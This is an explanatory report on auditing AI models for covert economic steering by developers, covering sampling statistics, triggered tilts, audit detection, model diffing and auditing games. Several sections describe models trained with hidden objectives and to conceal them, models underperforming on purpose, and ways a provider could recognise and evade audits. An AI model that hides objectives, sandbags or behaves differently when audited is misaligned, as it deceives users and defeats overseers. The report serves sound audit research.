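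The scores also have to be independent, and repeated answers to one question are not. If a model gives a cautious answer to "Should my state raise its minimum wage?", it will probably give another cautious answer the next time. Statisticians allow for this as follows, where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between questions:

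effective number of scores = total answers / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

An auditor who asks 40 questions 40 times each has 1,600 answers. If ρ, the correlation between scores on the same question, is 0.5, the answers are equivalent to only 1,600 / 20.5 ≈ 78 independent scores. Asking each question 400 times would raise that to just 80.

Asking the same questions before and after the change helps because it removes the fixed differences between questions. The number of questions needed then depends on how much the shift varies from one question to another. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.4 on a scale from −1 to +1, an auditor needs about 500 questions to detect an average shift of 0.05. Writing 500 questions about the minimum wage that aren't rewordings of each other would be hard.

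Asking a model the same questions repeatedly can show that its answers to those questions changed, but not that its treatment of the whole subject did.

### Steering that appears in few conversations

The developer could also add its sentence about small employers only in some conversations, for instance when the user mentions owning a business in a state that is about to vote on its minimum wage. If the tilt appears in a share p of conversations, the chance that n random conversations all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, the auditor needs:

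n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

| Share of conversations with the tilt | Random conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

By the same formula, if an auditor reads 3,000 random conversations and finds nothing wrong, the tilt could still be present in almost one conversation in a thousand. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would be nearly 100,000 tilted conversations daily.

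The auditor also has to recognise a tilted answer. An answer about the minimum wage that opens with job losses looks ordinary by itself. Suppose a judge model catches every tilted answer but also flags 1% of normal ones. In 2,995 conversations it would flag about 3 tilted answers and 30 normal ones, and the auditor would have no obvious way to tell them apart.

Comparing average scores does not help an auditor detect a tilt this rare. If the tilt shifts the affected answers by one standard deviation but affects only one conversation in a thousand, the overall average shifts by a thousandth of a standard deviation. By the sample-size formula, the auditor would need about 15.7 million independent scores per group to detect that shift. The MIT-led study of the 2024 election collected about that many answers in total, and most were repeats.

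An auditor who can guess the trigger needs far fewer conversations, because they can ask the same questions with and without the detail about owning a business. But there are many possible triggers. Combining 50 states, 20 occupations and 5 descriptions of a user's politics gives 5,000 kinds of user, and a trigger could also depend on the language, the date or earlier conversations.

The 3/p rule also applies only if the auditor's conversations resemble those of real users. An auditor who never writes as a restaurant owner with a payroll problem could send a million questions and miss a tilt that appears only in answers to restaurant owners. Outsiders know little about what real users ask. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that data on real conversations is concentrated in a few labs. Public collections lean towards casual use. In a pilot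 project, three outside research groups designed studies of Claude's usage data, but Anthropic collected the data for them.

### Tilt by emphasis and omission

A stance score records whether an answer supports or opposes a policy. It can miss an answer that takes no side but leads the reader towards one through which facts it includes or omits and how it orders them. Kröger and Barkett point out that even changes in framing that readers may not notice can affect their opinions.

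Anthropic ran a randomised trial on a closely related influence. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the important decisions themselves. To test it, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*) asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The specialists had to estimate the benefits of a fictional farming cooperative's advisory programme, then recommend expanding or ending it.

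The work involved four choices of method, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- measuring crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost
- adjusting for differences in the level of the outcome or using difference-in-differences
- assessing the whole membership or only the farms enrolled in the programme
- weighting farms by production or counting each one equally

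According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. The participants did not know this. A hidden system prompt gave the agent its positions and told it to stay honest and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

Across the four decisions about method, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the agent disagreed with a position participants had already taken, they switched 60% of the time.

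The direct push on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's positions on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This suggests that the agent influenced the conclusion mainly through those earlier choices.

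None of the participants suspected that somebody had assigned the AI agent its positions. Afterwards, 77% repeated its arguments when justifying their choices, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Asking users whether a model influenced them is therefore a poor test for steering. The Transmitter describes a similar result from research without AI. Manipulated listing prices swayed experienced estate agents as much as students, but the estate agents largely denied being influenced, while the students admitted it.

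The trial is a limited guide to economic advice because it used one task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but not the field. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, notes that the stakes were low and the task fairly value-neutral, and suspects that people are easier to influence under those conditions. A user with firm views on the minimum wage might resist more. The agent also argued openly for its option, so the trial measured the effect of an honest but one-sided case, not of a milder change of emphasis.

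The same approach would work for the hypothetical developer. Suppose an analyst asks its model to evaluate a state's minimum-wage increase. The model could suggest studying teenagers instead of all low-paid workers, or counting jobs instead of total earnings. Each suggestion would be defensible, and choices like these can determine the result, as Dube's estimates for California showed. An auditor who asked the model only whether it supports minimum wages would not see these suggestions.

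To detect such a tilt, an auditor could run the whole task many times and count the model's choices. The count would need a comparison, because an agent can have a strong and consistent preference without anybody steering it. When Herdağdelen and colleagues gave the agent no assigned positions, it still settled on the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick.

For ordinary answers, the auditor could list the main findings on a subject and record which ones each answer mentions and in what order. The results for two versions of a model might look like this:

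| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Average stance, from −2 (against an increase) to +2 (for) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Answers that mention job losses first | 45% | 75% |
| Answers that mention higher pay | 90% | 60% |

The stance score shows no change, but with 200 independent answers from each version, both 30-point differences would be more than six standard errors from zero. The weakness of this method is that it counts only what is on the auditor's list. If the developer told its model never to mention a particular study, and the auditor hadn't thought to list that study, the count would miss the omission.

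### Services that treat auditors differently

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position. The software ran the full emissions controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust during ordinary driving.

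An AI service could also recognise an audit. Auditors often send hundreds of similar questions from one account, use well-known survey items, work through the API or open new accounts with no history. The hypothetical developer could leave out its sentence about small employers whenever it saw these signs. There seems to be no public evidence that an AI company has done this on economic questions. A model might also answer survey questions differently even if nobody planned it. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models tend to assume an unidentified asker is a researcher or pollster.

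A more recent example, from outside AI chatbots, involves Meta's public library of advertisements. According to a Reuters report cited in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026), Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The library then looked cleaner to the regulators, although Meta had not introduced systematic screening of advertisers.

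Godinot and colleagues calculate how little a company has to falsify when it knows the test questions. They consider a program that makes yes-or-no decisions, and an auditor who checks whether two groups of people get "yes" at similar rates. To pass, the company must change at least this many answers:

answers to change = (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

With 400 test cases split evenly between two groups, a company can hide an excess gap of one percentage point by changing just two answers (1% of 200).

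To catch this, the auditor can include check questions whose normal answers they already know, perhaps from asking them earlier through the public service. If the company changes m of the n answers, the auditor includes k check questions, and the company fails to recognise each one with probability q, then:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m / n)ᵏ

When the company changes 2 of 400 answers and q is 0.8, the auditor has a 2% chance of detecting it with five check questions and an 18% chance with fifty.

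Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the test inside a larger one. For example, the company answers 2,000 questions and commits to those answers. The auditor then uses a cryptographic method called private information retrieval to read 400 of them without revealing which, so the company can't alter only the answers the auditor will read. By the paper's formula, changing about 220 of the 2,000 would be enough to hide the same gap with 95% probability, and an auditor using five check questions would detect the changes 37% of the time. Changing fewer might also work, because the formula gives a sufficient number, not the minimum.

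This protocol would be harder to use on a chatbot. It needs the company's cooperation, which a regulator might be able to compel but a university can't. A mismatch on one check question would also prove little, since a chatbot's answers vary anyway. The auditor would have to compare answers from the audit with answers from ordinary use, using the large samples already described.

Outsiders do have one advantage. They can ask new, naturally worded questions from ordinary accounts, without announcing themselves, and compare the answers with those the company gives to declared auditors. They need this second source because, as *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) shows, an auditor with only a single audit interface can't detect manipulation that meets the test's threshold, and asking more questions doesn't make up for the lack of an outside reference.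 *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) likewise concludes that an auditor needs some prior knowledge of what a likely set of answers looks like. On economic policy, that knowledge could come from saved answers or competitors' models.

A company could also pass an audit honestly and change its model afterwards. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, study a company that can change any of its model's answers except those to the audited questions. They prove that if the model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, no way of choosing questions protects the auditor better than picking them at random. For such a model, the answer to one question gives no information about the answer to the next. The proof covers yes-or-no decisions, and a language model's answers to related questions are usually related. But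 a developer can add an instruction about wage floors without changing the model's answers on rent control, so an auditor can't safely infer the model's answers on wage floors from those on rent control.

### The same answers from different histories

Even an auditor who could see how the model would answer every possible question about the minimum wage might not know why it leans one way. The developer could have told its raters to prefer answers that stress job losses, or the raters could have preferred those answers without instructions because they sounded careful. In principle, either process could produce the same answers, but only the first involves steering.

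Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why more questions wouldn't help:

odds of steering after seeing the answers = odds before × (probability of the answers if steered / probability of the answers if accidental)

If steering and accident would make the same answers equally likely, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the answers don't change the odds. An auditor who began by thinking an accident was four times as likely as steering would still think so after asking a million questions.

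In practice, different histories often leave somewhat different patterns in a model's answers, which moves the likelihood ratio away from 1. For example, an instruction about wage floors should affect fewer subjects than a surplus of business newspapers in the training data. But the auditor has to estimate how likely each pattern would be under each history, and can't do that from the answers alone. A developer could also choose a broad intervention that resembles an accident.

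An auditor can vary the question but not how the model was trained. Changing the system prompt in an API request or turning search off can reveal some causes outside the model, but not those in its weights.

### Terms of service, cost and retired models

Companies' terms of service often restrict automated use of their chat apps, and a company can close the account of anyone who breaks those terms. Auditors can instead use the API, which permits automation but leaves out much of what app users see, or test the app by hand. Secret accounts make it harder for the company to recognise an audit but may break its rules on identity. The legal risk depends on the country and the contract.

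Short questions asked through an API in the MIT-led election study cost roughly 0.3 cents per answer, so the 3,140 answers needed to detect a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation would cost about $9. Collecting the same number by hand in an app, at two minutes each, would take about 105 hours. Long tasks like the farm analysis cost far more to repeat than single questions, and people still have to check the judge model's scores.

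Once a company retires a model, auditors can't collect more answers from it, whatever their budget. Suppose an auditor saved 500 independent answers from the old version. Even with unlimited answers from the new one, the smallest shift they would have an 80% chance of detecting is 2.80 / √500, or about 0.125 standard deviations. To detect a shift of 0.1 with the same probability, they would have needed at least 785 old answers.

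Even when companies give researchers better access, that access can be unreliable. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues list several cases from social media. During a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook, the algorithm changed without notice. In other cases, platforms repeatedly delayed promised data or supplied data with errors that undermined published research.

### When a widespread tilt would be noticed

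Many of these limits may matter less in practice, because a tilt has to reach many people to change public opinion, and each conversation gives somebody a chance to observe it. If the hypothetical developer tilted one in ten of its answers on the minimum wage, an auditor would need only 29 random conversations on that subject to have a 95% chance of encountering a tilted answer. Outsiders could detect even a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, if it affected everybody, by pooling a few thousand answers.

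The reply is right about broad tilts if somebody collects the answers and has something suitable to compare them with, but not if it relies on users noticing by themselves. To the objection that users would recognise drastic changes in a model, Kröger and Barkett answer that people can't easily tell a subtle change from the ordinary variation between answers or check a wide range of topics by hand. Anthropic's trial supports them: all 50 participants worked with a steered agent for about an hour, and none suspected it. The researchers could see the effect only because different participants had agents with opposite positions.

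If a developer steered every user in the same direction, comparing different users' answers would not reveal it. Outsiders would need saved answers from before the change or a comparable model that had not been steered.

Steering can also affect many people while appearing in only a tiny share of conversations. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, tilting one in 10,000 would affect 10,000 conversations daily, yet an auditor would need to sample about 30,000 at random to be reasonably sure of finding one. Some steering could matter even if it reached few people. During a vote on the minimum wage, a developer might tilt answers only for the staff of one state legislature, perhaps a few hundred people. Random sampling would almost certainly miss those conversations, so outsiders would probably learn of the tilt only if some of the staff saved their answers and shared them.

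## What access to weights, training data and company records adds

If a developer tilted its model's answers on the minimum wage only for the staff of one state legislature, outsiders could send the model a million questions and miss it. Someone inside the company might find the instruction in minutes by searching the product's code and training files for the word "wage". Most auditors have more access than those outsiders but less than an insider, and how much they can establish depends on what the company lets them see.

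### Token probabilities

Some services show the probability that a model gives to each possible next token, which is a form of grey-box access. An auditor can then read a small shift directly instead of estimating it from many answers. Suppose a model continues "Raising the minimum wage would" with "reduce" 20% of the time before an update and 24% of the time after it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that shift by counting continuations, the auditor needs this many from each version:

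n = 2.80² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.24 × 0.76) / 0.04² ≈ 1,680

With token probabilities, an auditor needs only one request to each version of the model to detect a change in the next word after a given opening. But a change in one word after one opening doesn't show that the model treats the subject differently, so the auditor still needs to test many different openings.

Token probabilities can also help an auditor find rare answers. Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, extended an auditing tool called BLOOM, in which one language model invents scenarios, plays the user and scores the target model's replies for a chosen behaviour. Their version revises the user's messages after each round. It also changes how the target picks its words, by combining its normal probabilities with those it would have if a hidden instruction told it to show the behaviour:

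score of a token = log(normal probability) + β × log(probability under the instruction)

A larger β strengthens the method's effect. The method excludes tokens that the model would almost never produce normally, so the replies remain ones the model could plausibly have produced on its own.

Skapars and Manino tested steering on four small open models and eight behaviours, including political bias. Steering drew out more of the behaviour than BLOOM did in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour. They also counted how many ordinary replies it took to match one steered reply. For political bias, it took 63 for Qwen3.5-4B and 491 for Gemma-4-E4B, although the two models had scored almost the same without steering (28% and 27%).

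An auditor who suspects a rare tilt could use this method to find examples much faster than by random sampling. But the method pushes the model towards the behaviour, and it found some replies with the maximum score for every model and every behaviour tested. A biased reply obtained this way is therefore almost no evidence of what the developer did. Skapars and Manino describe their scores as a measure of how readily a behaviour can be drawn out, not necessarily of how often it occurs. A more informative test would be to compare two versions of a model and see whether one needs far fewer ordinary attempts to produce a biased reply. The method also doesn't work on services that return only text.

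### Comparing a model's insides before and after training

An auditor who has a model from before and after some training can look for what the training changed without guessing the subject first. The simplest method needs only the raw scores from which a model calculates its token probabilities. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both versions over ordinary web text and calculate, for every token at every position:

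difference = score after training − score before training

With the recommended settings, the method records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts, then lists the tokens recorded most often.

They tried it on a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had taught 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and then trained to hide what it had learned. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't belong in the dish. "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "chocolate" still came near the top of the list, and the tokens on the list related to at least a third of the beliefs.

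That count is a little generous, because Kocher and colleagues had the full set of beliefs to match the tokens against. They count "math" as a hit, for example, but an auditor without the answers might not see its significance. If the hypothetical developer had trained its model to be sceptical of minimum wages, "wage" and "payroll" might rank higher. The auditor would then know what to ask about, but not which side the training favoured. The tokens also depend on the text used. Spanish text produced colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, so an economic auditor should include text about wages, taxes and trade.

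With white-box access, the auditor can also compare the models' internal activity. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) averaged the difference in activity over the first five tokens of 10,000 random texts. They translated this average into words and also added it to the model's activity as it wrote. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments", and with the average added, the model answered a request for a joke with a pitch for high-growth shares. Across 33 specially trained models, an AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models.

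The special material in these experiments was easy to detect because the models had been trained on little else. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces that Minder and colleagues relied on, and they warn that models trained so narrowly may not represent ordinary chat training well. Kocher and colleagues' method was less affected, even with twice as much ordinary text as special material. Real post-training might include a few thousand examples about wages among millions on other subjects, and neither paper tested a mix close to that.

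The word lists also need interpreting. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explores having a second system describe the differences in sentences. This is difficult partly because researchers train the second system on one version of a model and then have to use it on another.

### Comparing the insides of different companies' models

Closed models seldom come with an earlier version to compare them with. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, instead compared models from different companies. They trained a program to describe the activity of two models as a mixture of thousands of patterns, some shared and some reserved for one model. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B they found a pattern connected with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Strengthening it made the model write propaganda about Tiananmen Square,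 and weakening it made the model give a more truthful answer instead of refusing. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B they found a pattern for American exceptionalism. Each pattern had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

This is better evidence than a difference in answers, because the researchers changed the pattern and saw the answers change. But most of the patterns found in only one model matched no meaningful difference in behaviour, and the researchers found the political ones by filtering for potentially concerning descriptions. The Communist Party pattern appeared in all five training runs and the American one in four. None of the patterns the researchers highlight concerns taxes, wages or trade.

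Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether the patterns came from explicit training or from the data. Their work, like Tam's analysis of Llama, shows what is inside a model but not how it got there. If an auditor found a pattern in the hypothetical model that raised the prominence of job losses, the auditor would know how the model produces its slanted answers, but not whether the company wanted them.

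### Auditing games

Researchers hold auditing games to test whether auditors can find a planted behaviour. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known one. The researchers trained a model to please reward models by exploiting their supposed biases, the same 52 beliefs that Kocher and colleagues later used. Four teams then investigated the model without being told what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the weights and training data.

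That result is weaker evidence for the value of deeper access than it is often taken to be, because only one team had limited access and it might have failed for other reasons. The training data also contained documents that described the biases, so a team that searched it could read about them directly. A second game involved five models, two of which had been trained to underperform on purpose. According to Kocher and colleagues, the auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

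In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which let them repeat the game thousands of times. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to disclose it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined one model at a time and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

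With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were black-box ones in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts:

- continuing raw text, with no chat format (58.0%)
- writing the user's next message instead of the assistant's (53.2%)
- continuing a reply whose first words the helper model had chosen (51.6%)

White-box tools helped with only some models. They raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. They made the investigator slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confession. One tool meant to make the models more honest cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models began to report faults they didn't have.

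One of the 14 behaviours comes close to economic steering. The model expresses scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. For one version of this model, the investigator's results depended heavily on its tools:

| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 16 |
| Sparse autoencoder, which splits internal activity into labelled patterns (white-box) | 8 of 16 |
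| Activation oracle, a model that describes another model's internal activity (white-box) | 14 of 16 |
| Many replies with chosen first words (black-box) | 15 of 16 |
| Many continuations of raw text (black-box) | 15 of 16 |

An auditor who only chatted with this model would almost certainly have missed that it opposed regulation of its own industry. The other figures are probably somewhat better than the tools would achieve on a new model, because Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted their tools using this one. The "black-box" methods here include having the model continue raw text and choosing the first words of its reply. Chat apps don't let users do either, so the public is in roughly the position of the investigator that succeeded once in 16 runs.

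All 56 models in the benchmark had something to find, so it doesn't show how often an investigator would report a bias in a model that nobody had steered. An investigator that makes ten guesses per model would wrongly accuse many developers.

### The case against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argued for deeper access in 2024, when outside audits of leading models consisted mainly of asking them questions. Google had told the European Union in 2021, while lobbying on the AI Act, that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs.

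The paper's main objection is that no finite number of questions can rule out a failure that the auditor didn't think to look for. An auditor who can only ask questions also can't examine the parts of a system separately, such as the model and the filter on its answers.

One of its examples concerns an auditor who wants to show that a model does not tailor its answers to conservative and liberal users. With questions alone, the auditor can only collect examples in which it doesn't. With white-box access, the auditor could train a classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which kind of user is asking. If the classifier fails, the model is probably unable to treat the two groups differently, which would be strong evidence that it doesn't. But a capable model's internal activity will usually reflect something as obvious as a user's stated politics, whether or not it affects the answer,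 so a classifier that succeeds is much weaker evidence that the model tailors its answers.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more favourable to black-box audits, noting that they work for any kind of model and avoid some of the risks of giving outsiders deeper access. AuditBench gives this view some support, since its best tools didn't look inside the model. But *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues for access to documents and data as well as weights, partly because documents and data can help auditors trace risks to "intentional choices", which no tool in AuditBench does.

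### Training data and company records

Records could answer questions that no test of the model can. In the minimum-wage case, they might include the following:

| Record | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | How many examples stress job losses, and how often the developer repeated them | Why the developer chose them |
| Instructions to raters | Whether the company told raters to prefer sceptical answers | Whether the raters did so |
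| Published rules of behaviour | What the company says it wants | Whether training followed the rules |
| Change log | Who changed what, and when | How much the change affected answers |
| Internal test results | Whether the company had found the lean, and what it did next | What caused the lean |

Training data takes the most work to check. But an auditor with the data, the weights from before post-training and enough computing power could repeat the post-training without the suspicious examples, even for a closed model. Repeating the full training of a leading model would cost far too much, though training a smaller model on the same examples might be a reasonable substitute.

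Instructions to raters are shorter and easier to read. An instruction to prefer answers with more caveats about wage floors would be close to direct evidence of steering. Most real instructions are probably vaguer. "Prefer answers that acknowledge economic trade-offs" sounds neutral, but raters could apply it more strictly to answers that favour a wage increase. The auditor would also need the raters' judgments to find out whether they did.

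The public can usually see only one of these records, the developer's published rules for its model. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both describe how the models should handle contested subjects. Outsiders can hold the companies to these rules, but a developer that was secretly steering its model would be very unlikely to disclose it there.

An auditor who asks a company for all its instructions about economic policy also has to trust that the company looked in the right places and handed over what it found. A change log is harder to falsify if the auditor can compare it with dated changes that outsiders have detected in the model's answers. If the answers on wages changed in March but the log has no entry for that month, the auditor can ask the company why.

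### The developers' own bias tests

Developers already have all of this access, and two of them have published tests of their models' political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. The company asks about each topic in five ways, from a strongly worded liberal version through a neutral one to a strongly worded conservative one. One of its own models, GPT-5 thinking, then scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, by looking for five faults:

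- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other when several are legitimate
- refusing to engage without a good reason

This is more realistic than a quiz, and the hypothetical developer's model would show the fourth fault. OpenAI found little bias in answers to neutral questions and moderate bias in answers to strongly worded ones, where liberal wording had the larger effect. Its GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than their predecessors.

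A developer could still pass this test while steering its model on one subject. If the minimum wage were one of the 100 topics, and steering raised the score on it by 0.5, the overall score would rise by only 0.005. OpenAI analysed its results by type of fault and tone of question, not by topic. It also left out web search, where a developer could favour some sources over others. OpenAI wrote the model answers that guided the scoring, so if it believed that any answer about wages should put job losses first, the scoring might well reflect that belief.

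OpenAI also applied the method to real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. Most of ChatGPT's responses presumably have nothing to do with politics. Up to 1% of its political responses could be biased if one response in 100 is political, and up to 10% if only one in 1,000 is.

In November 2025, Anthropic published its own test in *Measuring political bias in Claude*. The test used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair made the same kind of request from two opposing political perspectives, and a judge model checked whether the two answers were equally thorough and engaged. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic released the test, so outsiders can run it and add pairs about wages.

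A paired test will catch a model that writes a strong essay for one side and a weak one for the other. It is less suited to a question such as whether a user's state should raise its minimum wage, because that question has no opposite to compare it with. A model could argue both sides equally well on request and still put job losses first whenever it isn't asked to take a side.

Both companies openly adjust how their models handle politics, and OpenAI built its test for training as well as measurement. The results can show whether a model has moved towards its developer's announced goal, but they can't rule out another goal. A developer with such a goal could choose test questions that wouldn't reveal it.

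### Who has deeper access now

A few outsiders gained much better access in 2026. Anthropic announced in October that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, had access similar to that of its own employees. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, although the company may insist on narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as organisations that would work inside OpenAI.

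OpenAI's version is more limited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the programme doesn't meet chief executive Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

For detecting economic steering, the scope of the work matters more than the level of access. OpenAI describes the programme as an assessment of alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a planned four-month investigation by six Apollo staff into whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them or their successors under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well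 the company's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation. Neither organisation lists political or economic slant. "Manipulation" could perhaps include it, but both projects focus on models that act against their developer's wishes, whereas a steered model does what its developer wants.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR could publish only the private information that the companies approved.

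The arrangements could still be adapted to investigate steering. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses problems that arise earlier in development. Such testing also can't show which stage of training introduced steering. An embedded assessor could read the instructions to raters, compare versions from before and after each stage, and interview the people responsible. Somebody would have to add steering to the assessor's brief, and the company would have to agree.

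### What the law makes companies disclose

In the United States, the most relevant rule applies only to government purchases. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A violation therefore depends on intent, which is the hardest of the three claims to prove.

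The order then requires fairly modest evidence. Vendors can comply by disclosing system prompts, specifications, test results or similar documents, and officials are to avoid demanding weights where practicable. Under the White House budget office's December 2025 guidance, agencies likewise collect basic documentation about each model and can request more, including information about training and system prompts. The information goes to the agency, not the public, and a company may give its consumer app different instructions from its government product.

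The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could in principle investigate steering in consumer products. Another executive order, from December 2025, directed it to explain how the ban on deception applies to AI models, and the FTC proposed a policy statement in July 2026. Such a statement explains how the agency interprets existing law and doesn't require companies to publish anything. But if a company promised neutral answers while secretly instructing its model to stress job losses, that might count as deceptive. The FTC can demand internal documents when it investigates.

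The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using an official template. Companies have until August 2027 to do so for models released before August 2025. The summary covers every stage of training and names the largest public datasets and the websites that supplied the most text. An outsider could check whether those websites include any run by research institutes that oppose minimum wages. The summary would not show how many times the developer had used the institutes' reports in training, or what instructions it gave raters.

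The Act also requires companies to keep technical documentation that explains their main design choices and the reasons for them. The EU's AI Office can ask to see it, but outside researchers have no such right.

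## Telling a deliberate change from an accidental one

A researcher who finds that a model has become more sceptical of minimum wages can rarely make the developer explain why, and usually has to infer from public evidence whether the change was deliberate. Several ordinary causes could also have produced it, so the most useful evidence is whatever those causes would be unlikely to produce.

### What the innocent explanations predict

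| Explanation | What it predicts | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed training text | The base model and competitors' models lean the same way on many subjects | The lean appears overnight, or in one company's model only |
| Raters' views | The lean grows during post-training and covers many subjects | The base model leans just as much |
| Training for truthfulness or politeness | Answers move most where one side disputes established facts or uses offensive language | Answers move on a question where experts disagree politely |
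| Legal compliance | Answers change around the date of a law, at several companies, perhaps in one country only | No law covers the subject |
| General upgrade | Style, accuracy and refusals change too, and so do answers to control questions | Only one subject changes |

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) compared 20 conversational models with six base models on whether their wording resembled that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, which policies they recommended, how warmly they described 290 public figures, and how they scored on three political quizzes. The conversational models leaned further left, but Rozado wrote that this "does not necessarily mean" that anyone injects the bias deliberately. The people who rate a model's answers may apply the norms of the culture around them, or choose the answers they think their employer wants. In the second case,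 the company's reputation could tilt the model without anyone giving an instruction.

Rozado also considered that post-training might be neutral and that the difference between base and post-trained models might be an artefact. The base models scored slightly left on the other measures but near the centre on the quizzes, perhaps because they often answer quiz questions incoherently. Later work supports this caution. Bhatia and colleagues shifted a model's stances just by choosing one general-purpose dataset over another. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's lean was already present in its base version.

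The training text is a plausible source of that earlier lean. Rozado pointed to Wikipedia, journalism and academic writing, but thought they made up too little of the text to be a conclusive explanation. Ceron and colleagues found a leftward imbalance across whole collections of training text. They still found it when they checked three of the collections without an AI classifier, by counting news articles according to each outlet's known leaning. Right-leaning documents covered markets and taxation more, while left-leaning ones covered renewable energy and affordable housing more, so the slant a model picks up may vary from one economic question to another.

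Training a model to be truthful can also give it a political lean. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three sizes of model and four sets of facts, after removing the little political content they found in those sets. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and fact set, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. Differences in style didn't seem to explain most of this, and the researchers left the cause open.

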